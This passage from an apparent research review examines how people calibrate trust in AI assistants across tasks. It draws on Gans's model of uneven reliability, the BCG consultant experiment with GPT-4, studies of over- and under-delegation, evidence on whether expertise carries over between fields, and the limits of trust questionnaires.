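| Half the average error | 0 | 0.18 |
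| Equal to the average error | 0 | 0.34 |
| Twice the average error | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Four times the average error | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Knowing where the AI is reliable helps most when the AI is only just good enough, or not quite good enough, to use for everything. In the second row, using it without seeing its errors gains her nothing on average. If she can see them, she uses it for just over 60% of her tasks and gets about a third of the benefit of a perfect AI. In the last row, the AI is so much better than she needs that she would keep very few tasks for herself even if she could see its errors.

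Scaling up an AI, for example by training it on more data, shrinks its errors but may leave them just as uneven. If the bridge had twice as many supports in the same pattern, the gaps would be 1 and 4 metres. A person at a random spot would be in a gap of 3.4 metres on average, half as long as before, but the longer gaps would still make up 80% of the bridge.

### Which of these results depend on the model?

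Some of Gans's conclusions apply to any tool that is better at some tasks than others. Free and accurate information about each task can't make a sensible user worse off on average, since she can always ignore it. In practice, checking takes time, and it is worthwhile only if the mistakes it prevents would be worse than the lost time.

The inspection paradox is less general because it assumes that users' tasks are spread evenly along the line. Many people may ask mostly about common subjects, which AI companies have good reason to cover well. If 80% of a user's requests fall in the 2-metre gaps, her average gap is 3.2 metres, and the AI seems better to her than the average of 5 metres suggests. The student who mostly asks about commas is probably in this position. The paradox would apply better to someone whose work often raises unusual questions.

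The exact threshold of 1/(3λ) needs stronger assumptions: knowledge points scattered at random, answers that drift in one particular way, and harm proportional to the squared error. The formula also assumes that every answer is a number that can be slightly or badly wrong, whereas a tax deadline is either right or wrong. I would use the formula to understand how the stakes and the AI's coverage interact, but not to decide whether to use a real chatbot.

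The claim about scaling follows almost directly from Gans's assumption that new knowledge points appear in the same pattern as the old ones. Developers could instead work on the weak spots. With one 2-metre gap and one 8-metre gap between supports, the average gap at a random spot is 6.8 metres. An extra support in the middle of the long gap cuts this to 3.6 metres, while one in the middle of the short gap cuts it only to 6.6. Either way, the plain average of the three gaps is 3.3 metres, so developers judged by the plain average have no reason to prefer the more useful support. Current models are still much better at some tasks than others, but that doesn't show that Gans's explanation is right.

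### Tasks that users have written off

As Lee and See pointed out, people learn little about a machine they distrust, because they rarely use it. Suppose the user in the opening example has learned to do her own tax, and an update then raises the assistant's accuracy on tax from 35% to 90%. She could now get 88.3% of her requests right by delegating everything, but she stays at 78.3% if she never gives the assistant another tax question.

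Gans proves that the same thing can happen with single tasks. In his model, users delegate only where they are confident that the error is low enough, and they get feedback only on what they delegate. An improvement on tasks far from those doesn't benefit them unless they try something new.

The proof assumes that users draw no conclusions about tasks beyond a certain distance from those they have tried. Carryover can therefore help people out of the trap. A user who notices that the assistant's itineraries have improved may wonder whether its tax answers have too, and test one. Gans finds a similar effect between neighbouring tasks, where a pleasant surprise on one makes users less pessimistic about the other. People can also read about an update or hear of it from a colleague, which his model leaves out.

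Gans also assumes that updates never make an AI worse at anything. If they sometimes do, a user has to retest the AI on the tasks she trusts it with, as well as on those she has given up on.

### Consultants with GPT-4

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known workplace experiment on AI that is better at some tasks than others. The 2023 experiment randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, about 7% of the firm's consultants at their level, to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to use it.

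About half of the consultants developed a new shoe through 18 tasks, such as listing ideas for a neglected sport and drafting a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could do these tasks well. The other half advised a fictional company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. The researchers wanted this to be a problem that GPT-4 would get wrong without considerable help. The spreadsheet the consultants were given looked complete, but the accompanying interviews contained details that changed the answer.

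| Result | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of shoe work, from 1 to 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Correct choice of brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Coherence of brand advice, from 1 to 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Consultants with GPT-4 also finished the shoe tasks about 25% faster. On the brand problem, they were right less often, but graders who didn't know the correct answer gave them higher marks for coherence and persuasiveness. This was true even among consultants who chose the wrong brand. A manager who judged GPT-4 by how convincing the reports were would have thought it helped with both kinds of work.

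The instructions didn't protect people from GPT-4's mistake. Those who received them chose the right brand less often than those who had GPT-4 without the instructions, though this difference could be due to chance. They also spent less time on the problem, so they may have relied on GPT-4 more.

The experiment shows that access to an AI can help with one task and hurt on another that seems about as hard. It can't show how common such harm is, because the researchers designed the brand problem so that GPT-4 would fail at it. It also doesn't show that good experiences with GPT-4 caused the bad decisions. No consultant did both the shoe work and the brand problem, so none could have carried trust from one to the other.

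*Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* later analysed how 244 consultants worked with GPT-4 on a strategic problem. They are probably the same people who had GPT-4 for the brand problem, since that group also numbered 244. The most accurate were the 14% who kept control of the analysis. Others worked back and forth with the AI throughout, and Fortune (2026) reports that some of them asked it to check its own work and then believed its confident defence of a wrong answer. But the consultants chose how to work, so the better analysts may have been more likely to stay in control.

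These results are for GPT-4 as of April 2023. Margondai and colleagues conclude that AI has since overtaken human experts on many well-specified tasks with checkable answers, though it remains weaker at long projects and real novelty. The brand problem had a single correct answer and included all the data needed to find it, so a current model might well solve it. A firm that still avoids using AI for such problems because of this experiment could be in Gans's trap.

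### Too much delegation and too little

More recent studies have found people giving an AI work they could do faster themselves. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, ran three online studies with 2,691 people and short tasks such as adding 27 and 56 or finding a spelling mistake. When people could choose, they used a chatbot for 38% of the easy versions. A separate group had predicted they would use AI for 20%.

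People expected the chatbot to save them an average of 56 seconds per task. It saved 7.5 seconds, which was too little to distinguish from chance. On easy versions of the tasks, it made them about 10 seconds slower, mainly because typing or pasting a request takes time. If easy and hard versions were equally common, it must have saved about 25 seconds on the hard ones. Although the average saving was small, people could have saved more time by using the chatbot only for the hard versions.

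In the third study, the researchers had some people do two tasks with the chatbot and others do them alone, then let everyone choose whether to use it on two easy tasks. Those who had just used the chatbot chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. Use therefore carried over from one task to the next, but the reason could be habit rather than trust. The time lost was also only seconds. The tasks all took less than five minutes, so the studies provide little evidence about longer work.

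*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) cites other studies in which workers relied on AI more for hard tasks, even where the AI was less accurate. This can be the right choice if the worker's own accuracy falls further than the AI's. If the AI drops from 95% on easy tasks to 60% on hard ones, and the worker drops from 97% to 40%, she should do the easy tasks herself and delegate the hard ones. To know whether she chose well, a researcher has to measure her accuracy and the AI's on each kind of task.

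Studies of programmers show how hard it is to measure the benefit of AI when people choose their tasks. An experiment with early-2025 tools found that AI made experienced developers 19% slower, contrary to expectations. METR (2026) later estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for returning developers and 4% for new recruits, though both results are also consistent with no effect. METR considers these figures unreliable because AI may help much more with tasks left out of the experiment. If developers held back the tasks they most wanted AI for, they already had some idea of where it was useful, and an average over the remaining tasks would underestimate its value to them.

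The largest losses in the recent evidence come from delegating too little. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports a field experiment with 515 fast-growing startups. Researchers told some of the firms how other companies had reorganised their work around AI, which prompted them to look for uses in more parts of the business. Compared with the other firms, they found 44% more uses, mostly in product development and strategy, completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to win paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue.

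This suggests that many firms had never tried AI on some tasks where it would have been useful, and that learning from others can replace some trial and error. But the revenue gains were largest among the top tenth of firms, so a typical startup may have gained much less than the average. The examples could also have taught firms better ways to organise their work, in which case only part of the gain came from finding more tasks to delegate.

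## Does expertise in one field help people judge the assistant in others?

Researchers don't yet know whether expertise in one field helps people judge an assistant in others. Recent studies mostly compare experts with novices in a single field, and even then the experts don't always judge the assistant's work better. Knowing about AI doesn't reliably help either. People who know more about AI tend to expect more of assistants, and in one experiment they judged their own performance with ChatGPT's help less accurately than others did.

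### Three kinds of expertise

Studies use the word "expert" for an accountant who knows about tax, a machine-learning engineer who knows about language models, and someone who is very sure of her own judgement but may know little about either subject. These different kinds of expertise could affect reliance in different ways.

A user who knows a field can see when an answer in that field is wrong. She can also do many of the tasks herself, so the assistant has to be better before it is worth using. Her knowledge doesn't help her check answers in other fields, but she has accurately judged a sample of the assistant's work in her own, and she may or may not treat that sample as evidence about the rest.

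Knowledge of AI may help people judge the assistant in any field, because it concerns the assistant rather than the subject. A user who knows how language models tend to fail can watch for those failures on any subject. But she may also have read about models that prove theorems, and expect too much of the one she is using.

Self-confidence can change what people delegate without changing how much they trust the assistant. Suppose the accountant thinks the assistant is right 80% of the time on both tax and medicine, and that she would be right 95% of the time on tax and 40% on medicine. She will do the tax herself and give the assistant the medical question.

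### Newspapers and liars

The best-known idea about experts outside their field comes from a speech about the media by the novelist Michael Crichton (2002). He described a reader who finds a newspaper story on his own subject full of mistakes, then turns the page and reads the rest of the paper as if it were more accurate. Crichton called this the Gell-Mann amnesia effect, after the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, with whom he had once discussed it. He had no data, and told his audience at the start that he would offer only "bald assertions". Nielsen's *The “A” in “AI” Stands For Amnesia* is one of the commentaries that apply the idea to AI, and it also offers an opinion without testing it.

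Crichton thought the effect was limited to the media. In ordinary life, he said, people soon discount everything they hear from someone who keeps lying to them. One could therefore draw opposite predictions about an assistant from his speech, depending on whether people treat it like a newspaper or an acquaintance.

A third possibility is that the expert finds few mistakes in her own field and comes to trust the assistant too much in others. The table gives an invented example of each outcome. In each one, an accountant first expects the assistant to be 80% accurate on both tax and medicine. Where her experience with tax affects her trust on medicine, her estimate for medicine changes by half the difference between the accuracy she finds on tax and the 80% she expected.

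| Accuracy she finds on tax | How she generalises | What she then expects on medicine |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | She becomes warier everywhere | 70% |
| 60% | She treats the fault as limited to tax (Gell-Mann amnesia) | 80% |
| 95% | She is impressed and trusts it more everywhere | About 88% |

The wary accountant and the impressed one both judge the assistant in other fields by its work in accounting, and differ only in the quality of the work they saw. So if experts do carry their opinion over, they will trust the assistant too much in other fields when it is better in their own, and too little when it is worse. As assistants improve, more experts will presumably be impressed.

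Gell-Mann amnesia is also harder to defend for an assistant than for a newspaper. Different reporters write about physics and Palestine, but the same model answers questions about tax and medicine. Models that score well on one test also tend to score well on others. An accountant who finds her assistant unexpectedly poor at tax therefore usually has some reason to expect less of it on medicine.

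### Mistakes that only an expert notices

A person can trust an assistant more outside her own field because she notices fewer of its mistakes there, even if she remembers every mistake she caught in her own field. Suppose an assistant is right 80% of the time on both tax and medicine, and an accountant catches 90% of its mistakes on tax but only 20% of those on medicine. If she counts every other answer as right, the assistant will seem 82% accurate on tax and 96% accurate on medicine.

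Any wariness she brings from her own field could also wear off. Suppose she starts asking medical questions expecting 82% of the answers to be right, and gives that expectation as much weight as 20 earlier answers. If 48 of the next 50 answers look right to her, she will expect about 92% to be right, although the assistant is still wrong one time in five.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied how much people learn about an advisor when nobody tells them whether its advice was right. Participants answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an advisor, usually a language model. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, a helpful model argued for the right answer and an unhelpful one argued for the wrong answer.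 The fifth tested how far people would still follow the advisor.

When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, helpful models persuaded them 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21%. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues conclude that both kinds of model were equally persuasive. An expert can check the assistant's answers herself within her field, but outside it she may be in much the same position as the participants who received no feedback.

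The first of the four experiments somewhat resembles Crichton's newspaper example. Its 123 students first discussed questions they had felt sure about, and learned each time whether the model was right. They then discussed a last question they had felt unsure about. When the model had been right every time, 95% changed their answer, and when it had been wrong four times in a row, 61% still did. The researchers estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance because they were so unsure.

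The students' distrust therefore carried over to the unfamiliar question, but most of them still followed a model they had just seen fail repeatedly. But they weren't experts. By design, half of the answers they had felt sure of were wrong, and the last question came from the same mix of subjects as the others. An accountant with 20 years' experience might react more strongly to four bad answers about tax, or decide more quickly that they have nothing to do with medicine.

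### Experts and novices in the same field

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals at a technology company 30 minutes to work on a data-science problem with an AI agent. The task was to predict which employees would leave a firm, using data that didn't record who had left. If someone just pasted in the instructions, the agent would use some of the data to invent a substitute measure of leaving and then predict that measure from the same data, so the resulting accuracy of 90% or more was meaningless. Of the 15 notebooks that contained a trained model, 11 had this flaw.

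| Result | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for understanding their own solution | 51% | 22% |
| Average score for the validity of the work | 59% | 50% |
| Finished the code and produced example results | 2 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Noticed the circular reasoning in their model | 2 people | Nobody |

The experts understood their work better but finished less of it. Two designers with little data-science experience handed in complete notebooks but scored zero for understanding. Three experts also scored zero. They had left most of the work to the agent and hadn't used their knowledge to check it, and one of them ran out of time before he could review what it had produced.

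Experts also tended to trust AI more, with a correlation of 0.51 between expertise and willingness to delegate to AI. This fits the idea that experts are impressed by AI in their own field. But with only 20 people, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The measure of expertise also mixed all three kinds, combining years of experience with how confident people felt and how often they did such work with AI. People who often use AI for data analysis probably trust it with that work, however much statistics they know.

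Ma and colleagues found that participants who trusted AI more were much more confident in their work, but found no clear link between trust and the quality of that work.

In medicine, experts were stricter than novices in one study and more generous in another. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert each judged advice on drug treatment in 70 answers from physicians and 70 from a chatbot. The table shows how many answers each evaluator thought contained a factual error.

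| Evaluator | Physicians' answers | Chatbot's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 5.7% | 45.7% |
| Advanced | 7.1% | 32.9% |
| Expert | 17.1% | 55.7% |

The expert found more errors than the other two evaluators in both the chatbot's and the physicians' answers. The gap between the two sources was almost the same for the beginner (40 points) and the expert (39 points). All three evaluators preferred the physicians' answers at least 97% of the time. But there was only one evaluator at each level, so the differences between them may be due to individual habits rather than training. The evaluators also disagreed a good deal about which answers contained errors.

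*When AI speaks like a specialist* compared specialists in inflammatory bowel disease with other clinicians. The specialists rated answers about the disease 4.32 out of 5 on average, and the others rated them 3.95. But these averages cover answers written by people as well as by ChatGPT-4, and the specialists correctly identified only 34% of ChatGPT's answers. The specialists may have given higher ratings because they could be more certain that a correct answer was correct, whoever wrote it. ChatGPT-4 is long out of date, so the ratings are better evidence about raters than about chatbots.

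Expertise sometimes hardly affects people's ratings. In *ExPerT* (2026), a study of how to adapt answers to what users know, average ratings of a model's helpfulness and relevance stayed between 5.8 and 6.4 out of 7 at every level of expertise, from novices to self-described experts. Similar ratings don't necessarily mean that novices and experts judge answers equally well, since a novice may like an answer because it sounds right, while an expert may like it because she has checked it.

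### Has anyone compared the same person in two fields?

All these comparisons are between different people. They can show whether an accountant judges tax answers better than a nurse does, but not whether the accountant's tax experience helps her judge medical answers. To find that out, researchers have to study the same accountant in both fields. A search that wasn't exhaustive found no such tests, no survey in which professionals rated chatbots both in their own field and in others, and no study that compared lawyers with laypeople.

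One reason may be whom researchers recruit. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies of reliance in their review used laypeople or crowd workers, who do short online tasks for pay. In 45% of the studies, the tasks had nothing to do with the participants' expertise. Crowd workers are cheaper and easier to recruit than doctors, but researchers can't compare people's judgment inside and outside their field unless they recruit them for their expertise.

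*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) comes closest to comparing how the same person judges answers in familiar and unfamiliar areas. Participants had no special knowledge of the subjects, but for each question they said whether they knew the answer at once, might work it out with more time, or couldn't solve it. When they knew the answer, they could check the model's without help. When they were unsure, they seemed most likely to accept a wrong answer if it came with a short explanation of where it came from. So the same person can judge one answer well and the next poorly. The analysis doesn't show whether catching a mistake on a familiar question made anyone more careful on an unfamiliar one.

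*Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) surveyed the same people about several topics, including law and health, and found that regular users of language models trusted the models more than other people did on every one. Use of the models was the strongest predictor of trust in the survey. Even on personal relationships, where trust was generally lower, 38% of respondents had at least some trust in what the models tell them.

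Carryover would produce that pattern if people tried a chatbot on something familiar, liked the results and came to trust it on everything else. But the pattern would also appear if people who trust technology in general use chatbots more. The survey didn't separate lawyers' views on law from everyone else's, so it can't show whether knowing one subject makes people more cautious about trusting a chatbot on others.

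### Does knowing about AI help?

In the three-task experiment by Biswas and colleagues, each extra point on an AI literacy questionnaire was associated with a starting belief 2.27 points higher, after adjusting for general trust in automation and how much people enjoy thinking. AI literacy had no reliable effect on how often people delegated. *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) also found that people who reported more expertise in AI trusted language models more.

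People who know about AI may expect more of the assistant because they have used better models or read about what current ones can do, so their higher expectations aren't necessarily less accurate. But Biswas and colleagues used an equation that assumes AI literacy raises expectations equally on all three tasks, so it can't show whether AI-literate participants were better at predicting which tasks the assistant would do well. Users need that ability when they move to a new field.

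Knowledge of AI also failed to help people judge their own results in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 246 Americans solved 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test using ChatGPT-4o, which they had to consult at least once per problem. On average, they got 12.98 problems right, about three more than people who worked without AI in an earlier study. They thought they had got 16.50 right, more than any participant achieved. Participants who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly were more confident and less accurate about their scores.

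The participants also guessed that ChatGPT would solve an average of 16.54 problems on its own, almost exactly what they later claimed for themselves. Their scores were clustered, with 136 people getting 14, 15 or 16 right, as one would expect if many of them were passing on the same model's answers. Much of their apparent overconfidence may therefore have been too much trust in ChatGPT. Models have improved a lot since, so people would probably get more of these problems right today, which would shrink the overestimate even if their judgment had not improved.

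Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes the published version of the research. It had two experiments and about 500 participants, half of whom used AI. People using ChatGPT overestimated their scores even though the researchers offered extra pay for accurate self-assessment. They rarely sent it more than one message per problem. Those with higher AI literacy were again more overconfident.

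It isn't clear that knowledge of AI caused the overconfidence, because Fernandes and colleagues asked people to rate their own AI literacy after the task. Someone who overestimates her understanding of AI may also overestimate her test score. An objective test of AI knowledge would help separate knowledge from self-confidence.

There is also evidence that knowing about chatbots can help. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six obscure factual questions, such as which country has the most forest per person. A chatbot gave each participant three right answers and three wrong ones, and participants could look things up elsewhere. When the chatbot was wrong, people with higher chatbot literacy were more likely to answer correctly.

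These findings may differ because the tasks did. Someone who knows that chatbots make up facts can look them up, but knowing this doesn't help her see the flaw in a logical argument. If so, AI literacy would be most useful outside a user's own field when reliable sources are easy to find. The two teams also used different measures of literacy and studied different outcomes, so this explanation is only a guess.

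Yazan and colleagues also found that the decision to check depended more on the person than on the answer. Some participants checked regardless of the context, and others trusted the chatbot by default. If checking is mostly a habit, an accountant who checks every tax answer may check medical ones too, whatever she thinks of the assistant. But checking isn't enough if she can't judge what she finds. People who consulted another AI tended to answer more accurately, while those who used web search did not.

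*Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems* (2026) considered field knowledge and AI literacy separately. Participants relied on the model's analysis however much they knew about the field, and the most knowledgeable didn't question the model at greater length. The paper counts this as support for its hypothesis that people with limited knowledge rely heavily on the model. But since everyone relied on it, this is better evidence that field knowledge made little difference. AI literacy seemed to make up for some of the missing field knowledge, because participants who had it wrote better requests and assessed the recommendations more critically.

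### Confidence and knowledge

The three-task experiment shows how self-confidence can change reliance when trust stays the same. Among people with equal beliefs about the assistant, 10 extra points of self-confidence multiplied the odds of delegating by about 0.86, so someone who would otherwise have delegated half the time would do so about 46% of the time. Ten extra points of belief in the assistant had a slightly larger effect in the opposite direction.

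Suppose this also holds for the accountant, whose self-confidence is 90 on tax and 40 on medicine. If she trusts the assistant equally in both fields and delegates half of her tax questions, she would delegate about 68% of her medical ones. This estimate comes partly from comparing different people, so it may not describe one person who moves between fields. Participants' confidence before trying a task also had no detectable effect on whether they delegated its first question.

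People can be confident about things they don't know. When Jones and colleagues tried out their questions on 90 students, the students were right 47% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, but their average confidence was 64 on a scale from 0 to 100.

Confidence gave people some protection from bad advice. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, advisors were better at persuading people of the truth than of a falsehood only when people had been confident in their original answer. On the final question of the first experiment, when participants were unsure, models persuaded 82% of them when arguing for the wrong answer and 76% when arguing for the right one, a difference that could be due to chance. An accountant is more likely to be unsure about a medical question than an accounting one, so she may find a wrong medical answer as convincing as a right one.

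Enjoying careful thought may help her more there than her knowledge of tax. People who scored highly on need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys thinking, resisted persuasion best in these experiments. In the three-task experiment, they also started with slightly lower expectations of the assistant, though that result narrowly missed statistical significance. But resisting persuasion only helps when the advice is wrong, and neither study tested whether these people were better at telling good advice from bad in a field they didn't know.

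## Should trust be measured once or task by task?

Researchers can use a single overall score to rank users by how much they trust an assistant, or to follow public opinion from year to year, but the score can't show whether users trust the assistant on the right tasks. That requires asking about each task separately and comparing the answers with how reliably the assistant performs that task. Most established questionnaires produce only the overall score.

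### Questionnaires about a whole system

The most widely used questionnaire about trust in machines is the Trust in Automation Scale, which Jian and colleagues published in 2000. People rate 12 statements, such as "I am confident in the system", from 1 to 7, and the researcher averages the ratings. A student who uses an AI assistant to correct her punctuation and answer her tax questions would have to decide which of those tasks to think about when rating "the system".

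*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) tested the scale on newer technology. In the first of its four studies, 270 Americans each read about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant that helps people choose a phone plan, or a medical diagnosis app, which performed either well or badly. Average trust was 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations higher when the technology performed well, so the scale clearly distinguishes good systems from bad ones. But each participant rated one application doing one job, so the study couldn't test whether the scale can detect when someone trusts a system for one job but doubts it for another.

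The researchers then cut the scale to three statements, about confidence, reliability and trust. Scores on the short version also fell when participants read about an assistant that lacked integrity, although none of the three statements mentions fairness or honesty. An overall score can therefore drop for different reasons, and a researcher who has only the score can't tell which.

Another common questionnaire, which *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* lists as TiA, has six separate scales, including one for reliability and competence. These give more detail, but they divide trust by the reasons for it rather than by task. The student would still have to give a single competence rating covering both commas and tax law.

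Scales made for language models mostly work the same way. *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals’ trust in Large Language Models* (2025) introduces one that separates people's feelings of closeness to the models from their readiness to rely on them. Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues describe another, PT-LLM-8, in *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*. Its eight items all begin "I trust my primary LLM will", meaning the language model the person uses most. People rate from 0 to 10 how far they trust it to be accurate, handle their data securely, obey the law and so on.

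Yankouskaya and colleagues tested the scale on 752 people in the UK who used a model almost daily or relied on it heavily. People who rated their model highly on one item tended to rate it highly on the others, which supports adding the eight ratings into one score. This pattern doesn't show that they trusted the model equally on every task, because no item mentions a specific task.

One item, on whether the model will perform well across different topics and situations, comes close. It had the highest average of the eight, at 7.95, while data security had the lowest, at 5.93. But someone who thinks her assistant is excellent at grammar and terrible at tax might answer 5, and so might someone who thinks it is mediocre at both. Yankouskaya and colleagues suggest that breadth can be a valid cue of trustworthiness for general-purpose systems. Their data show that users treat it as one, but they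 would have needed to measure the models' accuracy to show that it is valid.

A questionnaire can also cover a single subject. In *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026) developed one for health advice from AI and tested it on 385 British adults. A researcher could compare those scores with how good the advice is, but she would need a second scale with matching wording to compare trust in health advice with trust in tax advice.

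### Ratings, percentages and choices for each task

The simplest way to compare trust across tasks is to name each task and ask for one rating. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) reviewed ways of measuring trust in automation and found that researchers most often wrote their own measures, many of them a single question. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) point out that few researchers check whether these measures work. A single answer is also noisy, since people may misread the question or be in a bad mood. A rating of 4 out of 5 doesn't correspond to any particular accuracy, so it can't show whether someone trusts the assistant too much.

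Asking people for the chance that an answer is right, as in the study by Biswas and colleagues, solves the last problem because researchers can compare that chance with the true accuracy. But it measures only what people believe. The student might think a tax answer is 80% likely to be right and still not trust it, because a mistake would cost her too much. Some people also say 50% when they mean they have no idea.

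Measuring trust through behaviour doesn't depend on how questions are worded. According to *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, people who trust a system tend to follow its recommendations, watch it less closely and hand over more decisions. A researcher can count these choices separately for each task. However, *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* points out that two people can both choose to rely on a system when only one of them thinks highly of it.

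How much people delegate to an AI tool, or bid for one, can depend on their confidence in their own skill, so they may behave differently on two tasks even if they trust the AI equally on both.

| Measure | What the answer is about | Can it show differences between tasks? |
|---|---|---|
| General automation questionnaires | "The system" | Only if people fill them in again for each task |
| PT-LLM-8 | The language model a person uses most | No, because its items name qualities and not tasks |
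| TAIGHA | Health advice from AI | Only alongside a matching scale for another subject |
| One rating per task | A named task | Yes, but not whether trust is too high or too low |
| Stated chance | The next answer on a named task | Yes, and researchers can compare it with accuracy |
| Delegating, paying or checking | A choice on one task | Yes, but the user's skill, effort and stakes also affect it |

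### Splitting ratings into people, tasks and combinations

Suppose three users rate their trust in the same assistant on three tasks, from 1 to 5.

| User | Grammar | Travel | Tax | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Eli | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Fay | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Each rating has four parts: the overall average, how far the user's average is from it, how far the task's average is from it, and whatever is left over. For Dana on tax, the first three parts add up to 3 + 1 − 1 = 3. She gave a 4, so 1 is left over. For Eli on tax, they add up to 3 + 0 − 1 = 2. He gave a 1, so −1 is left over. The leftover is the person-by-task part. Dana trusts the assistant on tax more than we would predict from her general trust and the task's average rating, and Eli trusts it less than we would predict from his.

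With enough people and tasks, a researcher can estimate how much of the variation in ratings comes from differences between people, how much comes from differences between tasks, and how much is left over. Suppose, again with invented figures, that these variances are 0.30, 0.20 and 0.50, respectively. The leftover variance includes both random error and real person-by-task differences.

If she wants to rank people by their general trust, the reliability of her ranking is:

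person variance / (person variance + leftover variance / number of tasks)

Reliability here is the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences in general trust. It is 0.375 (0.30 / 0.80) with one task, 0.64 with three, 0.75 with five and 0.86 with ten. It rises because averaging across tasks partly cancels out the parts of each score that don't reflect general trust.

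The formula leaves out the variance between tasks because everyone rates the same tasks. That variance has to be included if the question names no task and each respondent thinks of a different one. A rating that reflects only the task each person has in mind then has a reliability of 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20 + 0.50), or 0.30. Adding more statements about "the system" may not help much, since someone who is thinking about her tax return at the first statement is probably still thinking about it at the twelfth. Her answers will agree with one another, so the scale will look reliable. The robot study by Soh and colleagues suggests this is a real problem, because scores on its general questionnaire mostly reflected the kind of task people had just watched.

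Even a score with a reliability of 0.86 doesn't help to find misplaced trust. Averaging over ten tasks removes most of the leftover variance from the score, but users' opinions on each task vary as much as before. A researcher who knew everyone's general trust perfectly could explain only 37.5% of the variation between people in their ratings of any one task. She would know that Dana is more trusting than Eli, but not that Dana trusts the tax answers as much as the commas or that Eli hardly trusts the tax answers at all.

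Some of the 0.50 is noise. To find out how much, the researcher can have people rate the same tasks twice, far enough apart that they don't remember their first answers. If the differences between first and second ratings have a variance of 0.40, each rating has an error variance of half that, 0.20. Subtracting that from 0.50 leaves a real person-by-task variance of 0.30, as large as the variance in general trust.

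### Do real ratings differ by task?

For *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, Bouyzourn and Birch (2025) surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, two-thirds of them in computer science. The students rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted ChatGPT overall and on each of 11 tasks. The table gives some of the average ratings and shows how closely trust on each task correlated with overall trust.

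| Task | Average trust | Correlation with overall trust |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising | 3.05 | −0.04 |
| Explaining | 3.02 | 0.14 |
| Coding | 3.01 | 0.09 |
| Gathering information | 2.86 | 0.23 |
| Solving problems | 2.52 | 0.24 |
| Entertainment | 2.22 | 0.13 |
| Finding sources | 2.19 | 0.31 |

The correlations are weak. They average 0.12 across all 11 tasks, and even the highest, 0.31, means that overall trust accounts for about a tenth of the variation in trust on that task. In the invented example, a perfect measure of general trust would correlate with a single task rating at about 0.61. One overall rating is far from a perfect measure, so noise probably explains some of the difference. Still, using these students' overall ratings to guess whom to warn about ChatGPT's summaries would have worked no better than chance.

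The overall rating was about 3.2, higher than the average for any of the 11 tasks, so it wasn't an average of the task ratings either. The labels on the two scales differed slightly, which may explain part of the gap. Students may also have answered the overall question with their favourite uses in mind.

Bouyzourn and Birch emphasize the highest correlation. They think students who trusted ChatGPT's references, which it was known to invent, mistook confident writing for accuracy. But with 115 students, a correlation of 0.31 isn't reliably different from one of 0.24. Students also trusted ChatGPT least for finding sources, so on average they seem to have known about the problem.

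The published averages and spreads imply that the task accounts for only about 7% of the variation in the ratings. The rest comes from students who rated the same task differently. The published figures don't show how much of that is general trust, how much is particular students trusting the AI more for particular tasks, and how much is error. Bouyzourn and Birch would need to analyse the individual answers to separate them.

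It is also unclear what students meant by trust. One of the four students interviewed trusted ChatGPT with debugging because "either it gets it right or I still have the bug". His reason was that he would easily notice a mistake, which could be sensible even if ChatGPT were bad at debugging. Relatively few students used ChatGPT for entertainment or finding sources, so some of the lowest ratings may come from people who had never tried it for those tasks.

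In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), twenty computer science students each did five tasks with OpenClaw, an AI agent that can read files, run commands and send emails on a user's behalf. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how well it had gone, how much they trusted the agent, and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
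|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend one of three internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment was ready to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

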